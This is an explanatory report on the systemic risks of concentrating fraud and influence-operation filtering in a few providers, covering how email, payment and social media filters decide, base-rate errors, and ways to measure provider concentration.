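# Systemic risks of concentrating AI defence against fraud and influence operations in a few platforms

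## How fraud and influence filters decide what to block

Email services, payment companies and social networks use software to look for fraud and manipulation in what people send, buy and post. A small number of companies operate most of this software, both for their own users and for other firms. This concentration raises questions about what happens when one of these companies fails, who answers for its mistakes, and how much power it gains over the people who depend on it.

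A *filter* is software that scores a message, payment, post or account for abuse, then lets it through, holds it or blocks it. The company that runs it is the *provider*. Fraud means deceiving people for money. An *influence operation* is a coordinated attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, for example through fake local news pages that a foreign government funds. *Leverage* is the provider's power over users, who comply because they could not replace what they would lose if the provider refused them service. Filters for email, payments and social media differ in detail but follow the same routine.

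### An email

Suppose a shop sends its newsletter to 20,000 Gmail addresses. Gmail first checks where the mail comes from. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate them by attaching technical proof that they come from the domain they name. Google has enforced this more strictly since November 2025, and Gmail may reject mail that fails, either temporarily or permanently.

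Filters next consider the sender's reputation. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the main signals as the network address of the sending machine, the domain, the authentication result and what users have done with earlier mail. Gmail may also block a message because its wording looks like spam or because the sender has a history of sending spam, according to Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages*.

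The filter reduces all this to a score. Microsoft filters mail for organisations that use its cloud mailboxes, and on its published scale a 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means spam with high confidence. The score above which a filter blocks is the *threshold*. There can be several, each with its own action. By default Microsoft moves ordinary spam to the junk folder, where the recipient can still find it, and quarantines phishing, which is mail that impersonates someone to steal passwords or money. If Microsoft is highly confident that a message is phishing, the recipient cannot release it and can at most ask an administrator to do so. Microsoft deletes quarantined messages after at most 30 days. It can also remove a message from a mailbox after delivery.

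Recipients' responses then influence the filter's next decision. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. If all 20,000 newsletters reach an inbox, 20 complaints take the shop to the first limit and 60 to the second. A shop above 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that rate for seven consecutive days.

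### A card payment

When a customer of the same shop buys something by card, and the shop takes payments through Stripe, a payment processor, Stripe's filter scores the purchase before the payment goes to the card network. The score runs from 0 to 99 and is based on hundreds of factors about the payment and data from the other businesses on Stripe's network. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more counts by default as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk, and Stripe blocks high-risk payments unless the shop chooses otherwise.

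A payment that passes Stripe's filter goes on to a second one. The shop's bank sends an authorisation request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it (Visa, 2026). On the way, Visa checks more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond and passes a score to the customer's bank. The score reflects spending patterns and, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, uses up to two years of account history. So the bank can decline a purchase that Stripe allowed, and a customer who sees only a refusal has no obvious way to tell which company's filter was responsible.

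A payment with a mid-range fraud score need not be refused. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* mentions human review and extra verification, such as a request from the customer's bank to confirm the customer's identity. Setting the thresholds is a commercial choice. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists the options "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue". Stripe is moving its customers to these settings, which rely on separate models, from the single cut-off at 75. One optional control automatically tightens the threshold while a shop is under attack and relaxes it afterwards. A company's choice of threshold naturally depends partly on what mistakes cost that company.

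Payment filters get better feedback than email filters because cardholders usually object when a stolen card is used. The cardholder disputes the charge, or the shop refunds it and marks it as fraudulent, and Stripe's models learn from the result. This feedback has two gaps. Some banks settle fraud internally and never report it to the card network. The second gap is harder to close because a blocked payment can never be disputed, so the ordinary data can't show that it was legitimate. Partly for this reason, Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments, which lets it measure how often it blocks legitimate customers.

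### A social media account

A new Facebook account has no posts to assess, but a filter can use other signals. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, lists some that help to expose a disinformation campaign: how long the accounts have existed, where their users log in from, whether they are linked to past incidents, and whether the profile picture appears elsewhere. Each is weak evidence, because many honest people have new accounts and travel.

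The links between accounts matter more. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that lured people into a gift-card scam. The accounts claimed to be from many countries, but a small number of devices ran a very large share of them, and the posts contained coded strings that were apparently used to track the campaign. In another case, Meta removed some 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Conventional classifiers had almost nothing to analyse, but the accounts' names, strings of Hindi letters that no Hindi speaker could pronounce, helped expose them.

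When a provider has enough evidence, it can let software act alone or have a person review the case. Feerst gives the example of a model that automatically blocks an image once it is more than 95% confident, with human review as the alternative. When the target is a network, providers usually remove the whole network.

User reports are poor training data here. Many people who saw the gift-card bait took it for ordinary junk and had no reason to report a scam, and many donors to fake animal-rescue charities never learned they had been cheated. Reports can also be deliberately false. Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated complaints meant to get someone else's account or posts wrongly taken down.

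### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

A filter makes a *false positive* when it blocks something legitimate and a *false negative* when it lets abuse through. The expected number of each depends on the filter and on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are abusive. People tend to overlook the base rate, but it dominates the result when abuse is rare.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

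| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 200 | 994,005 |

The filter blocks 5,795 payments and 800 of them are frauds, which is about 14%. Six of every seven customers it turns away have done nothing wrong. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of abuses that the filter catches and *f* the share of good items that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocked items that really are abusive is

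*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% and the filter stays the same, the share of blocks that are correct climbs from 14% to about 62%. A provider that wants half its blocks to be correct at the lower base rate, while still catching 80% of the fraud, must cut wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 0.08% of good payments. Raising the threshold would also spare good customers, but it would let more fraud through. Whether stopping 800 frauds justifies refusing 4,995 legitimate purchases depends on the cost of each fraud and each wrongful refusal, and on who bears it.

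The example also shows how headline percentages can mislead. This filter gives the right answer on about 99.5% of payments, but a filter that never blocked anything would score 99.9%. Kumaran wrote that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure covers only false negatives and doesn't measure how much good mail goes to the spam folder. Feerst quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who told Congress in March 2021 that AI made more than 95% of the company's hate-speech removals. That figure doesn't show how many of the removals were correct.

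### Lists, shared parts and breakdowns

Many providers supplement their own data with *shared lists*, which are registers of suspect senders, links, merchants or files. Meta, for example, passes on the scam web addresses it blocks, and it exchanges fraud information with more than 95 partners. One company's discovery can then protect another's users, but its errors can also spread to other companies.

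A *common dependency* is a component on which several seemingly separate filters rely, such as a shared list or an AI model that many firms rent from one supplier. If its breakdown stops everything that relies on it, it is a *single point of failure*. A less obvious result is *correlated errors*, mistakes that different filters make on the same items more often than they would by chance. If one filter wrongly refuses a customer, the others may then refuse them too.

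When a filter breaks, it can *fail open* and let everything through, or *fail closed* and block everything. Stripe's payment filter fails open. If an error prevents scoring, Stripe labels the payment "unknown risk" and lets it proceed. The safer choice depends on what the filter protects.

### What language models changed

Until recently, filters could count suspicious words and compare addresses but could do little to interpret what a message meant. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can compare a post with a written rule and take context into account. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI was already offering for this work, on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The model flagged a quotation from a Malcolm X speech as a violation, yet explained the same passage when Boicel uploaded it as a screenshot. Boicel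 called the tests unscientific, and the model is now several generations old, so the results describe an early stage of the technique.

By 2026, language models were doing routine enforcement. Meta used automated pipelines built on them to remove a terrorist organisation's accounts as it tried to return, and found that software that interprets images let its investigators identify violating content about ten times faster. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was beginning to move more widely to more advanced AI in content enforcement.

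Scammers and influence operators also use AI. Every influence network that Meta described in its August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. One commercial operation based in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI company's model, which wrote relevant comments under the operation's own posts to make them look popular. Scammers use AI to produce profiles in bulk and translate their scam messages. Clumsy wording used to give many of these people away, but it no longer does so reliably.

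Meta argues that fake accounts can still be detected by their behaviour, because they must log in from somewhere, on some device, and act together. That is plausible, and the cases above support it. But the report can describe only the networks Meta caught. Its claim that behavioural detection "remains effective" is therefore based on a sample that excludes any network that hid its behaviour well enough to escape.

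### How influence operations differ from fraud

Unlike a fraudulent payment, a post in an influence operation often isn't wrong in itself. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that most of what these campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech from authentic users. For example, a Russian campaign that Meta removed in 2026 paid to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, while running surveys on whether Americans viewed him favourably.

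A filter for influence operations has to look for coordination and concealment. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy targets networks of accounts that deceive people about who is behind them, whatever their content or ideology. It reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central. Coordination alone cannot be the test, since party volunteers who all post the same slogan on the same evening are also coordinating. The accounts in a removed network are not always fake. In 2019 Gleicher announced that where fake accounts were central to a domestic campaign, Facebook would also remove the authentic accounts directly involved. Meta's current policy allows the company to spare real groups that an operation has infiltrated, provided their members had no part in it.

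Influence operations also seldom leave a victim who would complain. Fraud victims often stay silent, as the fake charities show, but their missing money leaves a bank record. Someone who read a true article because a hidden sponsor paid to promote it has lost nothing they could point to. Even the size of the harm is uncertain. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can make foreign campaigns bigger and better, but leaves open whether they shift public opinion.

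Without such reports, nobody can do the calculation used for payments on influence operations. The base rate is unknown, and so is the number of wrongful removals, because no later event like a disputed charge shows who was right. Meta publishes some technical traces of the networks it removes, which lets outside researchers check part of its work, but it keeps the login records and device data that would settle a disputed case.

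## Finding out who does the filtering

The shop that sent the newsletter could name some of the companies that filter its activity: Google for mail to Gmail users, Stripe and Visa for card payments, and Meta for its Facebook page. It would struggle to name others, such as the security firm that screens a corporate customer's mail or the supplier that sells fraud scores to a customer's bank. Judging how concentrated filtering is requires identifying these companies first, then choosing what to count, because each company's share depends heavily on the unit.

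### How each field came to have few providers

In the late 1990s volunteers did much of the email filtering. Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, and a few colleagues started the Realtime Blackhole List in 1997, and Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in 1998. Both projects published the network addresses of machines that sent spam. A receiving mail server looked up each sender's address and could refuse the connection if it was listed. Many organisations consulted the same lists, but each ran its own server and decided whether to act on an entry.

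Around the turn of the century, firms such as Postini began to sell filtering as a service. A customer redirected its incoming mail to Postini's machines, which forwarded whatever passed. In many cases this cut the mail reaching the customer's own server by 80 to 90%, according to EmailCloud's *The Rise of Cloud Email Filtering*, a short retrospective on a trade site. Proofpoint, founded in 2002, sold a similar service to large organisations. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a filter built in. Microsoft bought FrontBridge, a Postini competitor, in 2005, and Google bought Postini in 2007. From then on, an organisation that moved its mailboxes to Google or Microsoft got the filter in the same purchase.

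Berezin (2026) calculated in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that the share of popular mail-receiving domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Berezin, who runs a measurement project at the firm Live Direct Marketing, thinks the decline reinforces itself: the fewer independent servers remain, the harder it gets for them to have their mail accepted by filters tuned for the two largest providers. One reader of the article, who runs two small servers for relatives, replied that Gmail usually marks the family's mail as spam.

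Filtering in payments began with a single product, Falcon, which the San Diego company HNC Software started selling to banks in 1992. It used a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, to score each card purchase for fraud risk, and HNC trained it on records from many banks. Fair Isaac, best known for consumer credit scores, merged with HNC in 2002 and now trades as FICO. Visa introduced scoring inside its own network in 2005, and Mastercard later did the same.

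The networks then bought firms that sold fraud detection to others. Visa acquired CyberSource, which screens online orders for shops, in 2010, and Featurespace, which scores payments for banks, in 2024. Mastercard acquired Brighterion in 2017, Ethoca in 2019 and Ekata in 2021. As a result, one company can now score a purchase at the shop, in the network and at the bank, so three filters that look separate may have one owner.

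Social networks mostly built their own filters. Posts stay on the platform, and the largest platforms had both the engineers and the examples of past abuse to train their software. They share some tools, including a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, but each platform makes its own decisions. Concentration in filtering therefore largely follows concentration among social networks.

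Language models have added a layer of suppliers. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a primer for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, found that models for content moderation came mainly from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. A company without its own model typically adapts one from such a developer through further training or written instructions. Some start-ups do the same and sell the result to other platforms. A small forum that buys moderation from a start-up may not know which developer's model is used to filter its posts.

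### Counting mail providers from public records

Email is the easiest of the three fields to measure because delivery depends on a public directory, the domain name system (DNS). A domain that receives mail normally has an *MX* (mail exchanger) *record* there, which names the machine that accepts its mail. Sending servers look up this record to deliver a message, and researchers can look it up too.

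Berezin checks every day which providers receive mail for the million most popular domains on Tranco, a public ranking of websites. About 659,000 of them have an MX record. A program compares the name of each domain's preferred mail host with about 310 known patterns and assigns the domain to a provider if one matches. On 18 July 2026, Google received the mail of 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft that of 16.8%. Proofpoint, the next named provider, had 1.9%.

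A few weeks later Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, examined the same kind of list to find out which mail servers used encryption that could withstand a future quantum computer. They identified each server's operator mainly from its security certificate, a digital document used to prove the server's identity. Their counts imply shares of about 29% for Google and 20 to 22% for Microsoft.

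| Study | Date | Domains counted | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | June 2021 | 93,538 that stayed popular for four years | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | about 659,000 popular domains | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Park and colleagues | August–September 2026 | 508,116 popular domains with working encryption | about 29% | 20–22% |

The top row comes from *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021). The two 2026 studies find nearly the same number of Google domains, so the table is not evidence that Google lost ground between 2021 and July 2026 and regained it all by September. Park and colleagues' data point to about 146,500 Google domains, and *The State of Email Infrastructure* (2026), from Berezin's project, gives 143,171. The percentages differ mainly because Park and colleagues left out domains whose servers did not complete an encrypted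 connection on all three test dates. Dividing their Google figure by the roughly 666,000 domains with a usable MX record lowers the share to 22%, in line with Berezin's.

Trends are more reliable when measured within one study. Liu and colleagues tracked the same domains from 2017 to 2021 and found that the combined share of the five largest providers rose from 40.1% to 49.0%. Jukka Ruohonen found that about 24% of popular domains used Google or Microsoft in November 2019. Berezin compares this with the current 38.6% and infers a rise of about two percentage points a year. The methods differ, but the comparison is unlikely to exaggerate the growth because Berezin's method is stricter, counting only a domain's preferred mail host.

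The choice of domains matters at least as much. DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million domains, not just the popular ones, and finds that registrars, regional hosting companies and organisations with their own servers hold about three-quarters of the market. According to DNSArchive, this is probably because most of these domains are small business sites whose mail service came with their web hosting. It still considers Google and Microsoft dominant in corporate mail, where most mailboxes are. A count of domains also gives gmail.com, with all its personal accounts, the same weight as a bakery with one address. Newsletter senders need each provider's share of recipients, which can't be found from DNS records.

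### Filters that the mail records miss

An MX record can mislead even about the first company that handles a message. Liu and colleagues give the example of their own university. Mail for ucsd.edu goes to inbound.ucsd.edu, which looks like a university machine but belongs to Proofpoint. Mail for another domain, beats24-7.com, goes to an address that belongs to Google, but the filter there comes from a separate security company that rents space in Google's cloud. A researcher who looked only at the owner of the address would identify the wrong company.

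To avoid such mistakes, the team checked three pieces of evidence in order of reliability. They started with the server's security certificate. If that didn't identify the provider, they used the name the server gives when another machine connects, and they used the MX record only if both failed. They tested the method on 1,200 domains they had labelled by hand. On the hardest group, .com domains whose mail hosts had unique names, the MX record alone identified the right provider only 40% of the time. The combined method was right at least 97% of the time across the test groups.

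This casts doubt on the figure for domains that run their own servers. In *The State of Email Infrastructure*, 25.9% of domains match no known provider. Another 13.9% use a host with a generic name beginning with "mail", and 9.1% use one beginning with "mx". Those last two groups total 23%, suspiciously close to the 22.4% that Berezin describes as running their own server. Many of these domains may use a hosting company or a security firm under their own name, and Berezin acknowledges that the method can't distinguish them from self-run servers when the firm is Proofpoint or its rival Mimecast. Liu and colleagues, using a better test, estimated that only 7.9% of popular domains ran their own servers in 2021. The shift away from self-run servers is well supported, but the share that remains is probably well below 22.4%.

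Mail can also pass through one company's filter before it reaches the company that stores it. For example, the MX record of the video-call company Zoom points to Proofpoint, but Park and colleagues inferred from other evidence that its mailboxes are with Google. A census based on MX records counts zoom.us under Proofpoint and omits Google, although Google presumably applies its own filter when the mail arrives.

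Some mail providers use another company's filter. SendGrid, which sends bulk mail for businesses, groups its delivery statistics by the filter it believes each provider uses. It lists Cloudmark for the mail services of the cable companies Cox and Shaw, and Vade Secure for EarthLink. Most subscribers to these services have probably never heard of either filter. Ownership of the filters is also becoming more concentrated. Proofpoint bought Cloudmark in 2017, and in 2025 it agreed to buy Hornetsecurity, a German firm that had joined forces with Vade the year before.

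Some organisations filter mail on their own premises but still depend on a distant provider. One Proofpoint product is a machine in the customer's building that uploads mail and attachments to Proofpoint's cloud for analysis. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities, detected this arrangement through another public record, DMARC, in which a domain's owner names an address for reports on mail that fails authentication. If that address belonged to Proofpoint, the researchers assumed that the university used Proofpoint's filter. This method identified customers that an MX census would miss, but it would still miss a university that used the machine and sent its reports elsewhere.

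Different public records can put different providers in the lead. *Who hosts mail for more domains* (Spam Resource, 2024) counted the records that list who may send mail for a domain and found Microsoft ahead of Google by almost two to one. Its count of MX records gave a very different result, partly because many domains that receive mail through Google had no sending record naming Google in the expected place. Anyone who quotes a share should therefore say which record it came from.

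The best evidence comes from the headers of the messages. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) explains that each server that relays an email adds a line to its header recording the previous machine and the current one. A recipient can reconstruct the route by reading these lines in order. A regulator could learn more about organisations' filters by asking a sample of them for the headers of a few hundred ordinary messages than by scanning the whole internet. This method can miss filters that connect directly to a mailbox after delivery, so each organisation would also have to list the software that has access to its mail.

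Headers also matter for security, because one company's filter often trusts another company's servers. In early 2024, Proofpoint's servers accepted mail from Microsoft's cloud, and attackers exploited that trust to send an average of three million convincing forgeries a day. Li, Lu and colleagues include this case in *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, the largest study of email delivery routes among the works discussed here.

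### Payments, websites and posts

Nobody publishes the share of card payments that each fraud filter scores. The trade press reports the card networks' shares of spending, but these are a poor substitute because a bank may ignore Visa's score, combine it with FICO's, or rely on its own model. Suppliers advertise the number of cards they protect, but several suppliers may protect the same card. A national regulator could get a real figure by asking each bank which scores it uses and for what share of payments each score determines the outcome.

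The closest public evidence covers artificial intelligence in finance generally. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published it in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), drawing on surveys of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The three AI model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all named providers in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17%. These figures cover every kind of use, so a provider of a staff chatbot may count as much as one that scores every payment.

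Websites can also use companies such as Cloudflare, whose network stands between a website and its visitors, to screen out the automated visitors that fraudsters use to test stolen card numbers and open fake accounts. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) mapped the network addresses of popular websites and found that, of the addresses with an identifiable owner, 40.0% belonged to Cloudflare and 16.9% to Amazon. The top three companies together held 59.2%. The study counted address records rather than sites, which inflates the share of companies that assign several addresses to one site. An address also doesn't show whether the site has turned on screening, so the 40% figure probably overstates Cloudflare's use as a fraud filter.

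It also matters whether a site depends on a company wholly or only in part. Wang, MacMillan and colleagues (2021) made this distinction for the 10,000 most popular domains in *A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers*. Cloudflare alone hosted the home page of 18.9% of them, but 45.7% used it for at least some of their content. Similarly, if a bank has two fraud scores and can continue with either one, each supplier's share of customers overstates how much depends on that supplier.

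Wisniak found hardly any information on who develops and uses language models for content moderation, and there is no public figure for each laboratory's share. The European Union requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database and to state whether software made them. Researchers can use it to compare platforms by volume, though a platform that removes a lot of spam will dominate the total. The database doesn't name the model's supplier, so the only way to find that out is to ask the platforms.

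### One number for concentration

Once the shares are known, the *Herfindahl index* condenses them into a single number. Competition authorities use it to assess mergers. Take each provider's percentage share, square it and add up the squares. A single provider scores 100² = 10,000. Three providers with shares of 50, 30 and 20% score

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. The index can also be read as the probability that the same provider filtered two payments picked at random, here 38%.

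If all three providers consult one shared list of suspect merchants, the market for filters still scores 3,800, but the layer of lists scores 10,000, the equivalent of one firm, because one list serves 100% of payments. If the largest provider keeps its own list and only the two smaller ones share, each list covers 50% of payments and the layer scores 5,000, the equivalent of two firms. The index is worth calculating separately for the brands that customers deal with, for their owners and for each common dependency, because a market can look varied by brand and have almost no variety in a common dependency.

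The score of 10,000 doesn't measure how heavily each filter relies on the list. A provider that treats an entry as one weak signal among hundreds is much less exposed than one that blocks every merchant listed. Finding out how often the filters make the same errors requires testing them on the same items.

For email, the index depends heavily on which layer is measured. Berezin's shares for Google, Microsoft and Proofpoint contribute about 760 points. If the remaining domains are scattered among thousands of small hosts, they add little, and the market is about as concentrated as one with 13 equal firms. Park and colleagues' shares for Google and Microsoft give roughly 1,270 points, or about eight equal firms. Both figures are below 1,800, the level above which the American competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

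Li and colleagues found a very different result for the relays that emails pass through. They started with 2.4 billion emails that the Chinese provider Coremail handled between May and November 2024, and kept 105 million after removing spam, messages that failed authentication and messages without a complete intermediate route. The relays in these routes scored 4,000 on the scale used here (40% on the paper's own scale), which is equivalent to 2.5 firms of equal size. Microsoft took part in about 70% of the routes. Country scores ranged from 1,600 for Kazakhstan to 8,800 for Peru.

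These numbers reflect the particular senders that Coremail's customers correspond with, and a sample from a Brazilian or German provider might look different. Many relays are also mail hosts or tools that add a company's signature, so the index measures how concentrated mail routes are, rather than filtering alone. But a mail server that most routes share is a common dependency whether or not it filters anything.

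A regulator who wants to use the index has to collect each provider's share. Surveys most often report the combined share of the top three, which isn't enough to calculate it. The British survey's 44% could mean three providers with nearly 15% each, which contribute about 645 points, or one with 40% and two with 2% each, which contribute 1,608.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators, applied to one filter

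The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators for *criticality* and *substitutability* as well as market concentration, because a provider with a large share may be easy to replace, while a small one may be indispensable to the few banks that use it. It defines a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. Substitutability is how easily a firm can replace the service.

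Suppose a medium-sized bank rents a filter from an outside company to score its customers' card payments. The table matches some of the Board's indicators with questions about that filter.

| Area | The Board's indicator | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services | Does the bank list the filter as critical, and for which payments? |
| Criticality | Banks' maps of the connections behind critical operations | Does the map for card payments include the filter and the lists and models behind it? |
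| Criticality | Services named in recovery and resolution plans | Could the bank keep using the filter if the bank itself got into trouble? |
| Concentration | Critical services from a single provider or closely connected ones | Does the filter's owner also supply the bank's identity checks or the card network's score? |
| Concentration | Providers' market shares in the financial sector | What share of the country's card payments does this company score? |
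| Concentration | Supply-chain dependencies that providers disclose | Which cloud, model and shared lists does the filter need? |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching | How many months would a replacement need before it could block payments? |
| Substitutability | Number of competitive providers | How many rivals remain after excluding those with the same owner or model? |
| Substitutability | Relative cost and performance | How much fraud would a rival catch, and how many good customers would it refuse? |

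Suppose the bank replies that every card payment passes through the filter, that a replacement would take nine months and that its simple backup rules could cope for two days. The bank has a serious dependency, although the company scores only 10% of the country's payments, because the bank has no good plan for the time between the second day and the ninth month. If a rival were already connected and could take over within an hour, the filter would be much less of a worry, even if the company scored half the country's payments. The Board likewise considers these factors in combination, since they need not pose a systemic risk individually but can do so together when a service fails.

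The bank doesn't know the filter's national market share or whether its rivals depend on the same model, so a supervisor has to combine answers from many banks. The Board suggests counting the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services, and measuring the share of the sector's assets that those institutions own. If our medium-sized bank's filter also served the country's three largest banks, that count would reveal it.

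Supervisors' monitoring is at an early stage. The Board surveyed its member authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Their surveys generally didn't include AI providers, and assessments of criticality tended to rely on the financial firms' own judgement. A firm has some reason to play down a dependency that might bring it extra supervision. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth.

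That last area is also the hardest for the bank to assess. For language models, the Board recommends public sources such as leaderboards, which rank models by performance. Fraud filters have no comparable ranking, so the bank would have to run a rival filter on its own past payments and compare the results. Blocked payments never lead to disputes, so if the rival let through a payment that the current filter had blocked, the bank could not tell which filter was right.

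## What large providers do better, and whose losses they count

A medium-sized bank that rents its fraud filter would have good reasons to choose the largest supplier. Detection improves with scale, and a bank that built its own filter to avoid depending on a supplier would probably lose more money to fraud. But the supplier also influences how suspicious a payment must look before the filter blocks it, and it doesn't bear the same losses as the bank's customers.

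### Why detection improves with scale

Filters learn from examples, and many kinds of fraud are rare. If one kind accounts for one card payment in a million, a bank that handles five million payments a year will see about five cases, while a network that handles five billion will see about 5,000. Suppose 30% of these frauds begin with a tiny test purchase at a charity. There is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of the bank's five cases begins this way, in which case its filter cannot learn the warning sign. The network will see about 1,500 frauds that begin this way and can estimate the 30% to within about 1.3 percentage points.

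The benefit shrinks as the data grows, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If five rival networks divided the five billion payments equally, each would see 1,000 cases and could estimate the share to within 2.8 points, which is almost as useful. So this is a much stronger argument for a large network over a small bank than for one network over five. A defender of the single network can reply that some frauds are much rarer. If a fraud occurs in one payment in a billion, the single network would see five cases a year, while each of the five would see one.

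A provider can also use an attack on one customer to protect others. Suppose a scammer sends the same fake invoice link to staff at 200 firms, and a filter blocks a link after three people report it. Protecting every firm takes 600 reports if each runs its own filter and shares nothing, but only three if they all use the same filter. The real difference is smaller, since scammers change their links and many independent filters use shared lists of malicious links.

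Some signs of abuse are visible only to a provider with data on many accounts. Any one account in the gift-card scam might have looked harmless, but Meta could connect them because it held the login data for them all.

Finally, some costs hardly depend on the number of customers. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least five full-time employees, even without allowing for holidays. A firm with 50 staff can't justify that. A provider that serves 10,000 such firms can charge each of them for less than five minutes of the analyst's time a month. Providers can spread the cost of training a model in the same way.

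### How good the evidence is

Much of the case for pooled detection comes from the companies that sell it. Mastercard's *AI in financial services* notes that a card transaction usually involves about half a dozen parties, none of which has a full picture of the customer or the merchant. In it, Sudhir Jha, who heads Mastercard's fraud-detection business Brighterion, recalls that twenty years ago most institutions were resigned to losing 1 to 2% to fraud in purchases made without the physical card, and that they now regard anything above 0.01% as a failure. That would be a hundredfold improvement, but it is one executive's impression, and Mastercard doesn't separate the effect of pooled data from that of better software or stricter identity checks.

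Project Hertha, a more careful test, examined whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find criminal accounts. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran the experiment with the Bank of England in 2025. A bank sees its own customers, whereas the operator sees money moving between banks. The researchers used artificial payment data, so they knew which accounts were criminal. With the operator's help, banks found 12% more of these accounts than they did alone, and 26% more when the criminals' behaviour was new to the detection model.

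The gain for new patterns fits the argument from rare cases. But simulated criminals behave as their designers imagine, so the percentages may not hold for real transfers. The gain came from adding the operator's view to the banks' own filters, which is a reason to keep both.

Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, along with 10.9 million accounts connected with criminal scam centres. Meta told reporters that it took down 92% of those ads before anyone reported them, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Meta can remove scams on an enormous scale, but the 92% is a share of the ads it removed, so it leaves out scam ads that stayed up.

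PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* reports Meta's figure that facial recognition more than doubled the number of ads impersonating celebrities that it caught in tests. If the two filters were tested on comparable ads, the earlier one missed more than half of the ads that the new one could find. A firm without Meta's resources would have struggled to build the better filter, but Meta's users had relied on the weaker one for years.

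### The hijacked Siemens addresses

A recent case shows how fast a central monitor can act. Internet networks announce to one another which blocks of IP addresses they carry. A hijacker announces someone else's block, preferably an unused one, and can then send traffic from addresses with a reputable owner and no record of abuse.

Spamhaus tracks every large block of addresses that appears or reappears in the internet's routing tables. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT*, published on 4 December 2026, describes 31 blocks that began to reappear on 9 November, some for only a few hours. They contained about 150,000 addresses, of which 131,072 were in two blocks belonging to the German manufacturer Siemens. The network that announced the blocks had changed its registered name in October to that of NTT Communications, a Japanese telecommunications company. Spamhaus traced the network to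 a British-registered, Chinese-controlled business that advertises hosting services needing large numbers of addresses.

On 12 November, three days after the first address blocks reappeared, Spamhaus' system automatically sent listing notices to Siemens and to two companies that connected the impostor to the internet. None of them had replied by the December report. The addresses are now on two of Spamhaus' lists (Touil, 2026, *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network*). Mail servers use one to refuse messages, and network operators use the other to refuse all traffic.

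A small mail server would probably not have noticed any of this, because a message from one of the addresses would have seemed to come from a Siemens machine with a clean record. By looking up addresses with Spamhaus, the server benefits from worldwide monitoring. However, Spamhaus does not report how much abuse its listing prevented, and the abuse from address blocks that were active for only a few hours may have ended before the notices went out. Its lists also contain mistakes. Levine (2025), in *NANOG Mailing List IPV4 hosts are in Spamhaus RBL*, discussed the mistaken listing of servers for a network engineers' mailing list, but considered the error rate "quite low".

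### What a small service loses and keeps

Spamhaus doesn't run its users' mailboxes, so a company that keeps its own server can still benefit from this kind of scale. Other kinds are harder to get. A mail server with 300 users receives too few complaints to judge most senders by them. A shop that builds its own payment filter first sees a stolen card when the thief reaches its checkout, even if the thief has already used it at ten other shops. The shop also can't copy Stripe's method of altering the score on a small share of payments to count wrongful blocks. Altering the score on 1% of 2,000 monthly payments gives 20 observations, and perhaps none of them would be a payment the filter would have blocked.

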